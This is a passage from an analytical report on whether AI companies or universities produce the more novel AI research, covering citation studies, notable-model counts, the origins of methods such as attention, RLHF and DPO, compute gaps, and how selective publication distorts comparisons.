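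Company papers were closer to the field's main path. This could mean that companies steered the field, but they may also be good at spotting where it is already going. A company that starts work on a topic just before it becomes popular would end up near the main path even if academics would have chosen the same topic without it.

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023), a study by researchers in Warsaw, used 160,000 AI papers to estimate how likely a word or phrase was to pass from one paper to another that cited it. According to Warsaw University of Technology's *Large corporations or academia*, phrases from purely academic papers spread about as well as those from the largest technology companies when the researchers counted every phrase. When they counted only phrases found in at least two of the three groups (academic, company and mixed), the companies' phrases spread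 best. This second count is better evidence of influence than a citation count because it compares ideas that more than one group was using. A company's paper could still spread an idea further because it had better results.

Companies have a reason to want academics to build on their research. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm’s creation of proprietary knowledge*, found that an AI company went on to create more knowledge of its own when more outside research built on its papers, and when that research stayed closer to the company's original idea. Other organisations benefited too, but less. In an earlier paper, Jee and Sohn warned that a field can lose variety if leading companies invest heavily at an early stage, and suggested that governments support areas the companies neglect.

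### Company influence or the success of deep learning

Deep learning could have narrowed AI research without any pressure from companies, because it worked better than the alternatives on many problems and researchers had good reason to adopt it. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers concentrate on the leading technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. Each researcher gains from working on the leading technology, while the benefits of preserving an alternative go mostly to other people. These incentives apply to professors as much as to company scientists.

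The timing also suggests that companies' growing share of AI papers does not by itself explain why the range of topics stopped widening. That share almost doubled in the decade before 2020, but the range of topics grew for much of that time. When the range levelled off, the companies' share was no longer rising much.

Lu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis in structural biology, which changed greatly in the 2010s when cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, became much sharper. The technique came from academic research, yet the number of new ideas rose and then fell, as it did after AI breakthroughs. They conclude that the cycle doesn't seem to depend on corporate sponsorship. (One of them, James Evans, is affiliated with Google.) However, they didn't test whether keywords also became more concentrated in biology, so companies could still have contributed to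 that concentration in computer science.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Expands Scientists’ Impact but Contracts Science’s Focus*, found that the use of AI was associated with a narrower range of research in other sciences too. Scientists who adopted AI received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, which summarises a later version of the study. A reward of that size could draw researchers in both industry and academia towards the same methods.

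Lu and colleagues found that keyword concentration rose after the Transformer, which came from a company, but not after 2012, when University of Toronto researchers introduced AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom. This comparison supports the view that company influence contributed to the rise. But two breakthroughs are too few to establish a pattern, and the Transformer was useful for a much wider range of problems than AlexNet.

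The field probably narrowed mainly because deep learning succeeded, though companies probably strengthened the effect and influenced which applications received most attention. Researchers could separate the two causes by following academic groups before and after they gain or lose a company partner, and comparing them with similar groups whose ties didn't change. If companies shape academic agendas, groups that lose a partner because a company closes a laboratory or ends a grant programme should gradually return to other topics. They should keep studying the same topics if deep learning's success alone explains the narrowing, unless they can no longer afford the computing power.

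An easier test would use subfields where companies publish little, such as medical imaging. If research in these subfields concentrated on deep learning as quickly as language processing did, direct company involvement can't have been essential. If it remained more varied, the case for company influence would be stronger, once researchers had ruled out that deep learning worked less well there.

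## Leading models, and the compute and data behind them

Companies built more than 90% of the leading AI models of 2025, according to the most widely used list. This is probably the best evidence that companies now drive the breakthroughs, but it concerns performance, cost and use more than new ideas. The methods used in these models have more mixed origins, and universities often did the earliest work on them.

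### Counts of leading models

Liang and colleagues examined 173 well-known language and vision models from seven decades, almost 80 percent of them from the last ten years. Each had at least 1,000 citations, wide acceptance among researchers, the best performance of its time and a role in large projects. Around 2012, most of the leading models came from academic teams. In 2022, company teams produced 25 and academic teams 2. Academic teams also wrote most of the papers, so the gap was even wider relative to the number of papers each group wrote.

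Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a larger database of more than 3,500 models and marks some of them as notable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, used a copy from February 2026 to count the notable models released in 2025:

| Team | Notable models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Academia | 1 | 1.1% |
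| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

OpenAI released 19 of these notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Between 2014 and 2025, Google contributed to 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, contributed to 26 each. Industry's share of notable models rose from 60 percent in 2023 to nearly 90 percent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

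Counts of notable models differ between sources. The full 2026 report credits the United States with 50 in 2025 and China with 30, but the online summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. Epoch AI keeps adding both new and old models, which may explain the difference. Five or ten extra models would not eliminate industry's lead. There is no full count for 2026 yet. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which republishes the figures by sector, was current to 26 November 2026 and marks that year as incomplete.

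### How a model gets on the list

Epoch AI considers only trained models, and marks one as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
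- equivalent historical importance
- equivalent notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The cost criterion favours companies directly. If the most expensive model so far had cost $500 million, the cut-off would be $5 million. A company that spent $6 million training a familiar design would qualify automatically, while a university that invented a better design and tested it for $50,000 would have to qualify another way.

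A model can also qualify through citations, but a university's model might need several years to collect 5,000, whereas a company's model can meet the cost criterion on the day of its release. Epoch AI also adds the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add others. Industry's share of the latest year's models could therefore fall a little as more academic models qualify and Epoch AI adds them. Epoch AI's database page still lists a cut-off of 1,000 citations, so the institute has apparently raised the threshold.

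These biases can't explain the whole gap, because a university model that set a record on a recognised benchmark would qualify, and few seem to set such records any more.

The counts also depend on how teams are classified. According to Our World in Data, a model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from each sector. A team of 15 company researchers and 5 professors is 25 percent academic, so it counts as industry, although it would count as mixed in the studies of papers. Tsinghua took part in four of the notable models of 2025 and the University of Illinois in three, so some university work may be counted as industry.

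### Why a leading model may contain little that is new

Epoch AI gives examples of works that it leaves off its list of notable models. One is an early theory of learning machines, which was historically significant but had no trained model. Another is a paper on how performance in board games changes with computing power, which used small models and set no records. Both might score well on a measure of novelty. The list also leaves out new datasets, proofs and training procedures unless someone trains a notable model with them.

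A company can set a record by enlarging an existing design. OpenAI's GPT-3 was very similar in design to GPT-2, but it had about 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), up from 1.5 billion.

But enlarging a model can also lead to a discovery. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) credit the GPT-3 paper with a new way of using language models, by putting a few examples of a task in the prompt instead of retraining the model. They admit this is one of their more controversial choices. The method was arguably the most original part of the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI might not have found it with a small model.

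A list of influential papers gives universities a much better result. Stanford HAI identified the 100 most-cited AI publications from each year. Academia had the most in every year from 2021 to 2024, while industry teams had 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. Industry wrote 11.5 percent of all AI publications in 2024, so 6 percent of the top papers would be less than its share. (The two counts may treat mixed teams differently, and Google alone took part in seven of the top papers of 2024.)

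That is a surprising reversal, since the citation studies found that company papers were more likely to be highly cited. None of those studies covered papers published after 2021. Companies may have lost some of their advantage since then, perhaps because they publish less about their best models. The pattern may also differ between the top 100 and the top tenth, which contains about 25,800 publications in a year with 258,000.

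### Where five methods came from

Tracing the origins of a method can be easier than judging the novelty of a whole model. The five methods below are all important in current AI systems, and how much credit industry or academia gets for them depends heavily on which work is chosen as the starting point.

Neural attention lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. When a translation system chooses its next word, it scores each word of the original sentence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average. The method came from academia. Dzmitry Bahdanau of Jacobs University Bremen and Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal introduced it in 2014.

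The Transformer followed in 2017. Earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time and added attention to that process. The Transformer relied on attention throughout, which made it much easier to train on many words at once. Nearly all of its eight authors worked at Google, but Aidan Gomez, an intern there, listed the University of Toronto. One academic in eight is well below Epoch AI's 30 percent threshold, so Epoch counts the Transformer as industry. Under the usual rule for papers, Gomez's affiliation would make the team mixed.

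Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Researchers add noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, then train a network to reverse the steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley published the idea in 2015, but its images were not yet impressive. Three Berkeley researchers made the method competitive in 2020. In 2022, a group from universities in Munich and Heidelberg, with a co-author at the company Runway, modified the method to work on compressed images, so it needed far less computation. This work led to Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

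In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, one model learns to predict which output they prefer, and another learns to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known version in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI was still a non-profit at the time, although most studies count it as a company. University researchers had already trained software on people's feedback. Brad Knox and Peter Stone did so at the University of Texas in the late 2000s, and a group in Paris used comparisons between behaviours in 2011.

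Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which six Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, achieves much the same result without the second model. It trains the language model on the comparisons themselves:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

In the DPO loss formula, an answer's gain is how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the answers that people preferred. The Stanford group derived the formula from the goal that RLHF already had, so the group's contribution was mainly mathematical. Meta later used DPO to train Llama 3.

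| Method | First paper under that name | Sector | Another step that could be the breakthrough | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention | 2014, Montreal and Bremen | Academia | Transformer, 2017 | Industry |
| Transformer | 2017, Google | Industry | Neural attention, 2014 | Academia |
| Diffusion models | 2015, Stanford and Berkeley | Academia | Diffusion on compressed images, 2022 | Mixed |
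| RLHF | 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | Industry | Learning from people's feedback, late 2000s | Academia |
| DPO | 2023, Stanford | Academia | RLHF, 2017 | Industry |

Academia published the first paper on three of the five methods, and industry published the first on the other two. Academia could get credit for all five if only the earliest step counted, because the Transformer depends on attention, and DPO depends on RLHF, which also has academic roots. Credit for putting a method into widely used products would usually go to a company.

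Looking for the earliest step favors academia, because universities were doing AI research for decades before most of today's AI companies existed. Almost any method will have an academic precursor if traced back far enough.

### Larger counts of methods

Five chosen examples can't show what share of new methods each sector produces. Cottier and colleagues worked more systematically. They started with a survey of language models and traced each method to the earliest paper they could find. They then checked which methods were used in the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Of the 26 methods on their final list, 14 came from Google, 5 from OpenAI and 3 from Meta.

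Those figures compare companies with one another. Cottier and colleagues left out any method whose authors were all academics, such as the Adam training procedure, so their list of 26 can't show academia's share. They also dropped methods with no clear origin, such as weight decay, which discourages a network from relying on very large parameters and has roots in a 1943 Soviet mathematics paper. Even a study that kept academic methods would probably understate academia's contribution if it dropped those with old or unclear origins.

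At least one of the 26 methods was partly academic work. Cottier and colleagues credit Google with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size. Its three authors all listed the University of Toronto as an affiliation, and only Geoffrey Hinton also listed Google.

Databases can also get affiliations badly wrong. OpenAlex linked AlexNet to OpenAI because Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's authors, was working there when a journal reprinted the paper in 2017. The original 2012 paper had no company authors. GPT-3 initially had no link to OpenAI. These errors matter most for citation averages and short lists of famous papers, since a single paper can have tens of thousands of citations.

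Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, included academic work. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Barnett's sector labels add up as follows:

| Type of innovation | Industry | Academia |
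|---|---|---|
| Model design | 7 | 1 |
| Data and its preparation | 2 | 2 |
| Cheaper computation | 5 | 2 |
| Scaling laws (how to divide a budget between model size and data) | 2 | 0 |
| Training across many chips | 8 | 1 |
| Training procedure | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

Industry produced about 81 percent of the innovations. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek produced 5 of the 17 innovations in its own model. Without those five, industry's share would be 24 of 31, or 77 percent, so this bias makes little difference.

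Academia's share also seems to have shrunk. It produced 4 of the 10 innovations from before 2020 but 3 of the 26 since then. With numbers this small, chance could explain the drop, though it matches the trend in notable models.

Barnett's labels have no category for mixed teams. LLM.int8(), a way of running large models with less memory, counts as industry although its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The list also excludes later stages of training, so it leaves out RLHF and DPO. Innovations inside closed models are missing too, which probably makes industry's share too low.

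A more basic problem is that the count gives every innovation the same weight. The Transformer is one entry, and so is raising one setting in the method for encoding each word's position in a text. A third entry is DeepSeek's confirmation that someone else's technique worked. All three are useful, but few people would call them equally novel.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on totals. In its experiments, most innovations brought only small efficiency gains. Together they improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing. A sector could therefore produce most of the innovations and still miss the few that mattered most.

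Barnett's list is good evidence that companies developed most of the methods that leading language models now use in pretraining. It doesn't show how influential companies have been in other parts of AI, such as medical imaging or robotics, or how original the methods were.

### How compute and data help companies

The gap in computing power, or compute, between industry and academia opened over the past decade. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described a long-running shift of high-compute research from academia to industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the same trend in *Science* in 2023. According to MIT Sloan, they found that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this "compute divide" had coincided with fewer purely academic teams in the most expensive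 areas of research, especially large general-purpose models.

Cottier and colleagues found that Google's largest publicly announced training run grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years. They estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 500,000 times Barnett's estimate of 4 × 10¹⁹ for all the models in the Transformer paper.

By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, and Stanford HAI reports that this capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Public schemes for researchers have far less. Isambard-AI, a national machine at the University of Bristol that fully opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, or 0.03 percent of the world total if each is worth about one H100. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because companies use much of their capacity to serve customers. But a single large company can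 still devote far more capacity to experiments than a national scheme has for all its users.

More compute helps researchers partly because some methods show their full benefit only in large models. Suppose a new design reduces the compute needed by 5 percent in a small model and by 60 percent in a model 1,000 times larger. A university that could afford only the small test might reasonably drop the idea, while a company could run the large test and discover the greater saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some real innovations save more at larger scales, and that their benefits depend on continued investment in compute.

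Researchers with more compute can also run more experiments to check their ideas, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. If each idea has a 2 percent chance of working, a group that can test 10 has an 18 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while a group that can test 200 has a 98 percent chance. The second group would look far more inventive even if its ideas were no better.

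Data is harder to compare because companies rarely disclose what they have. According to MIT Sloan, businesses collect large datasets from users and devices in their ordinary operations. A company with a search engine can see which results people click and test a change on millions of users, which no university could easily reproduce. Private data may explain why company papers on language processing combined more distant datasets.

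A private dataset doesn't always help the field. The Toronto group could build AlexNet because ImageNet was available to other researchers. A company that kept an equally good dataset to itself might improve its own products without helping others develop new ideas.

Companies can also use their own AI models, including unreleased ones, for research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI contributes to the company's AI research and development. Its model Claude led about 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervised. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks and had Claude rate how automated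 they were, so the ratings could be biased. The tasks presumably include much routine engineering. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They asked leading models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. These results suggest that in 2026 AI was speeding up companies' research more than it was inventing new training methods by itself.

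### Whether resources make research more novel

Compute almost certainly improves performance. Researchers have found that a model's results change with its size, data and training in a way regular enough for companies to plan around. But compute isn't the only factor. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute did this largely by choosing its training data carefully.

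The evidence that compute makes research more novel is much weaker. If compute had a large effect, company papers should score higher on novelty than academic ones. They scored lower in the study by Liang and colleagues and about the same in the one by Zhao and colleagues. Compute might still make company papers more novel, while commercial goals could be lowering their scores. But neither study recorded how much compute each paper used, so nobody can separate the two effects.

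Barnett provides some indirect evidence by estimating how much compute each of the 36 innovations took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100 chips, which many university groups could manage.

The Transformer is the most striking case of a leading model whose experiments a well-equipped university laboratory could have run at the time. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) used one machine with eight chips to train all its models, and together the chips had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. At full speed, the reported experiments would have taken about five and a half days (4 × 10¹⁹ operations at 8.5 × 10¹³ per second). Google's advantage was probably more in its people and its large translation service, which gave them a reason to work on the problem.

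An important weakness of these estimates, which Barnett acknowledges, is that they include only the experiments in the published papers. The Transformer's developers may have tried many designs that failed. If they ran 20 failed experiments for every successful one, they would have needed 21 times as much computing. A small laboratory might have given up before finding the design that worked.

The academic innovations on the list took less compute than the industry ones. Among those that needed a significant amount, the median was about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for academia and 10²² for industry, or roughly 25 times as much. Some of this gap exists because more than half of the academic innovations are from before 2020, when everyone used less compute. Academics can still do compute-intensive work if somebody gives them access to the hardware. Berkeley researchers developed a method for handling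 very long texts on the equivalent of about 400 H100s, the second-largest amount of hardware that Barnett recorded.

The computing used for each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s. Most universities have far fewer, so the Transformer, which was developed with modest computing, may be a poor guide to what academics can contribute to pretraining in the future.

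Researchers with little compute can choose problems that need less of it. Barnett suggests that a shortage of compute could lead researchers towards different kinds of innovation. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which removed an expensive part of an existing method, is one example. Another is Muon, a training procedure that came out of an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon cut the record time by 21 percent in October 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train one of the largest open models, so a method found through a small, cheap test also worked at a very large scale.

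Open models also help universities, which can study and modify models they couldn't have afforded to train. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked institutions by the number of papers they published on large language models, which measures only the amount of work. Companies dominated the early years, but by 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua, Zhejiang and two other Asian universities. The paper suggests that access to open models is one reason.

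Public computing schemes could provide a much better test. They usually have more applicants than they can serve, and reviewers rank the proposals. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it over the next five years. The two groups should be similar in ability, so later differences between them would show how much compute improves benchmark results and whether it also raises novelty scores.

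## Research that is never published or patented

AI companies can afford far more experiments than universities, but outsiders see the results of only some of them and cannot measure the novelty of the rest. If companies decide what to disclose partly by how original it is, their published work could look more or less novel than academic work even when their research as a whole is equally original.

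### How selective disclosure distorts a comparison

Suppose a university and a company each have 100 projects, and 10 of each one's projects are highly novel. The university publishes all 100. The company publishes 50 of its 90 ordinary projects but only 2 of its 10 highly novel ones, and keeps the rest to itself. Highly novel work then makes up 10 percent of the university's papers and 3.8 percent of the company's (2 of 52), even though it makes up the same share of their projects.

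The opposite error occurs if the company publishes its most original work to impress people and doesn't write up routine projects. Selective disclosure can also hide a real difference. In the last row of this table, the company does twice as much novel work as the university, but the two appear equal.

| Company's projects | Ordinary ones published | Novel ones published | Highly novel share of published work |
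|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 highly novel | 50 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 3.8% |
| 10 of 100 highly novel | 20 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 28.6% |
| 20 of 100 highly novel | 45 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 10% |

The size of the error follows a simple rule:

odds among published work = true odds × (share of novel projects published / share of ordinary projects published)

In the first row, the company has 10 novel projects and 90 ordinary ones, so the true odds are 10/90 = 0.111. It publishes 20 percent of the novel projects and 55.6 percent of the ordinary ones. The published odds are therefore 0.111 × 0.20 / 0.556 = 0.04, which matches 2 novel papers to 50 ordinary ones.

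Secrecy alone therefore doesn't distort the rate. If a company published 5 percent of its novel projects and 5 percent of its ordinary ones, its papers would still show the correct rate of novel work, but anyone who counted them would badly underestimate how much novel work it did.

Mild selection is also enough to produce the gaps that researchers have found. In the language-processing papers, the odds of being highly novel were 1.39 times as high for academic papers as for company papers before controls. If universities weren't selective, equally inventive companies would produce that gap by publishing 50 percent of their ordinary projects and 36 percent of their novel ones (0.50 / 0.36 = 1.39), and nobody could detect this from the papers.

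### What companies leave out

According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), from GPT-3 onwards OpenAI and much of the industry kept training procedures secret and stopped releasing their models' weights (the trained parameters). That date is a little early for methods, because the GPT-3 paper still gave the model's size and design. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

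Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code and only 4 with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

Stanford HAI thinks reported parameter counts probably understate how much the largest models have grown. The largest reported models have had about a trillion parameters for three years, but the developers of some of the largest models stopped reporting their size, while estimates of the compute used in training kept rising.

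Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that companies disclosed least about training data and compute. Some of the fall is probably because the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025. The total score also covers matters such as how companies monitor the use of their models, so it is only a rough guide to secrecy about research.

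Companies publish long documents about their closed models. Google DeepMind promises more information in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) than in earlier cards, including about training data, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model's capabilities and each version's safeguards. But judging a model's originality requires knowing how the company built it.

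An incomplete report can also get a misleading novelty score. Suppose a full description of a model contains 20 technical terms, which make 190 pairs, and 38 of those pairs are unusually distant. Its entity-distance score is 38 / 190 = 0.20. If the company leaves out five datasets that appear in 30 of the distant pairs, the remaining 15 terms make 105 pairs, 8 of them distant, and the score for the same model falls to 8 / 105 = 0.08.

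### Companies that still release methods or weights

The same company can be open about one model and secretive about another. Google releases the weights of its Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* provides a technical report and weights that anyone can use and modify under the licence. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) outlines Gemma 4's training data, as EU law requires. OpenAI has also released the weights of its gpt-oss models.

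Several Chinese companies release the weights of their main models. DeepSeek has also explained many of its methods, which is why Barnett could list the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 but not those in closed models.

A company can release a model's weights without explaining its research. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 on the transparency index and Alibaba 26, both below the average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla contrasts them with a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code. With only the weights, other researchers can run and adapt a model, but they may not be able to tell which training methods made it good.

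### Stricter rules on publishing

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists at the company, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the parts of the report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today.

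Meta tightened its publication rules in the same year. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reports that Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, had to put papers through an additional review, and that Meta wanted the laboratory to contribute more to products. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, told colleagues he might resign as its chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that he was also unhappy about another scientist's appointment, so his reaction doesn't reliably show how severe the new rule was.

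Both accounts rely on unnamed staff, and neither shows how many papers the companies held back. An embargo also only delays papers. But a rule that applies to "strategic" papers is selective, and selective withholding distorts comparisons. Researchers could test for this by comparing DeepMind's papers before and after the change with papers from companies that kept their old rules. If DeepMind is holding back its most novel work, its published papers should have become less novel.

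Company secrecy can also limit what academics publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what independent evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets. A university group that tested a model on such terms might have to leave out some of its findings.

Companies' share of conference papers began to fall before these changes. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that the share of experimental papers with a company author has dropped since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found a similar turning point in funding. Industry funded less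 than 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11 percent in 2020, but the share has since fallen to roughly 10 percent.

The five conferences published about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies may have published more papers and still lost share to universities.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. Their evidence is indirect. They checked papers for seven things that help other researchers repeat an experiment, such as code and open datasets. Company papers included them less often than academic papers before 2018 and more often afterwards. This fits the suggestion, because a company has little reason to withhold code that its rivals can't profit from. But companies may also have become more careful, and the difference between the sectors over the whole period was not statistically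 significant.

Conference papers are a poor guide to how openly companies share their most valuable work. In 2024, 64 percent of the experimental papers at these conferences provided code and used open data, but only 4 percent of the notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code.

Some discoveries first appear outside papers and patents. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of its models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Alpöge announced the result on social media instead of in a preprint, and other mathematicians confirmed it within a day. Anyone who relied on a database of papers would miss the announcement, and might credit the discovery to the first university mathematician who wrote a paper about it.

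### Why companies publish, patent or keep secrets

Publishing helps a company recruit, improves its reputation, and lets it learn from outsiders who build on its work. The main drawback is that rivals can use the work sooner.

Suppose a new training method is worth $2 million a month to a company until its rivals have it too. Rivals would discover it on their own in 12 months, but would be using it in 2 months if the company published. Publishing would therefore shorten the company's advantage by 10 months and cost it $20 million. With a six-month embargo, rivals would have the method after 8 months, and the cost would fall to $8 million. If rivals were going to discover the method in 3 months anyway, immediate publication would cost only $2 million.

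A company should publish when it expects to gain more from publishing than it loses by revealing the idea to rivals. Rivals will probably take longest to think of the most original ideas, so companies have more reason to keep those secret. Judging companies by their published research would then make their research look less novel than it is.

Companies want to protect valuable ideas, which don't always score high on novelty. A company might hide a conventional change that makes its language model 30 percent cheaper to train, and publish an unusual project on crop disease that has no commercial use. Its papers would then look more novel than its research as a whole. Whether papers overstate or understate the novelty of corporate research depends on how closely novelty scores follow commercial value, which nobody has measured for unpublished AI projects.

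A company that wants to protect an idea can choose between a patent and secrecy. A patent makes more sense for something that rivals could copy by examining the product, such as a new way of correcting text on a phone. A training method runs on the company's own computers, where outsiders can't see it. If the company patented the method, it would have to disclose it to rivals and would then struggle to prove that they were using it.

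A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, far longer than most training methods stay useful. Keeping a method secret costs less and has no time limit, but it gives no protection against a rival who has the same idea independently, and secrets are hard to keep when researchers often change employers. A company that only wants to be free to use its own method can publish it instead, because nobody can then patent the same idea as new.

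Because of these choices, company patents are likely to overrepresent visible product features and underrepresent the methods used to train leading models. Universities' choices about what to patent create a separate bias.

### What the dates of the data leave out

The rule changes of 2025 can't explain the results of the main team comparisons, which cover earlier years. Liang and colleagues studied papers up to 2020, Chow and Poon studied papers up to 2021, and Zhao and colleagues studied papers and patents up to 2022. Companies may have been selective about what they published in those years too, but Google published the Transformer and BERT during that period. If companies have since become more secretive about their best ideas, the same comparison of papers from 2026 could favour academia more strongly even if neither sector's research had changed.

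Newer data can only partly solve this problem, because most of these studies measure influence over five years. In December 2026, the latest papers with five complete years of citations are from 2021.

US patent applications usually become public 18 months after their earliest filing date, so a search in January 2024 would have missed most of those first filed after July 2022. Applicants can ask for earlier publication, and those who seek protection only in the United States can ask the patent office to keep the application secret until it grants the patent. If it never does, the invention may never become public. Because companies own most of the patents, a comparison of the two sectors' most recent output would miss more of industry's than academia's.

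### Missing affiliations

Some papers in the databases have no record of where their authors worked. Zhao and colleagues filled these gaps by hand, which is feasible for 17,783 papers but not for the 399,881 that Chow and Poon took from OpenAlex.

If the gaps are random, they only make the sample smaller. They can do more harm in papers by mixed teams, because a paper counts as purely academic if the database has the professor's university but not the engineer's company. If this happened to 10 percent of the 3,652 mixed papers on language processing, the mixed group would lose about 365 papers to the academic group. Those papers would make up 3 percent of the academic group and hardly change its average.

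Records of company research may be more likely to have gaps. Some technical reports name a company team as the author, and researchers don't have to name their employer when they upload a paper to arXiv. A report that a company posts only on its own website may not be in the database.

### Academic work that nobody records

No university publishes all its research, although the university in the worked example did. Failed experiments rarely lead to papers, and a project may end unfinished when a student graduates. Conferences also reject many papers, and authors abandon some of them.

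Rejection could make academic research look less novel than it is. Zhao and colleagues cite several studies showing that reviewers find it hard to identify highly innovative work. For example, a university might submit all 100 of its projects, 10 of which are highly novel. If reviewers accepted 4 of those 10 and 60 of the other 90, only 4 of its 64 published papers (6.3 percent) would be highly novel, compared with 10 percent of its projects.

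Companies and universities submit to the same conferences, so this bias may largely cancel out when the two are compared, though not completely if they respond differently to rejection. A doctoral student who needs publications may send a rejected paper to one conference after another, while a company team may move on to its next product. ICLR makes rejected papers public, so researchers could compare the novelty of accepted and rejected papers from each sector, although this would miss work that was never submitted.

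Unpublished negative results are probably the larger loss. An unusual combination of ideas is still novel if it fails, and risky ideas presumably fail more often. The sector that takes more risks may therefore have more of its novel work missing from papers and patents.
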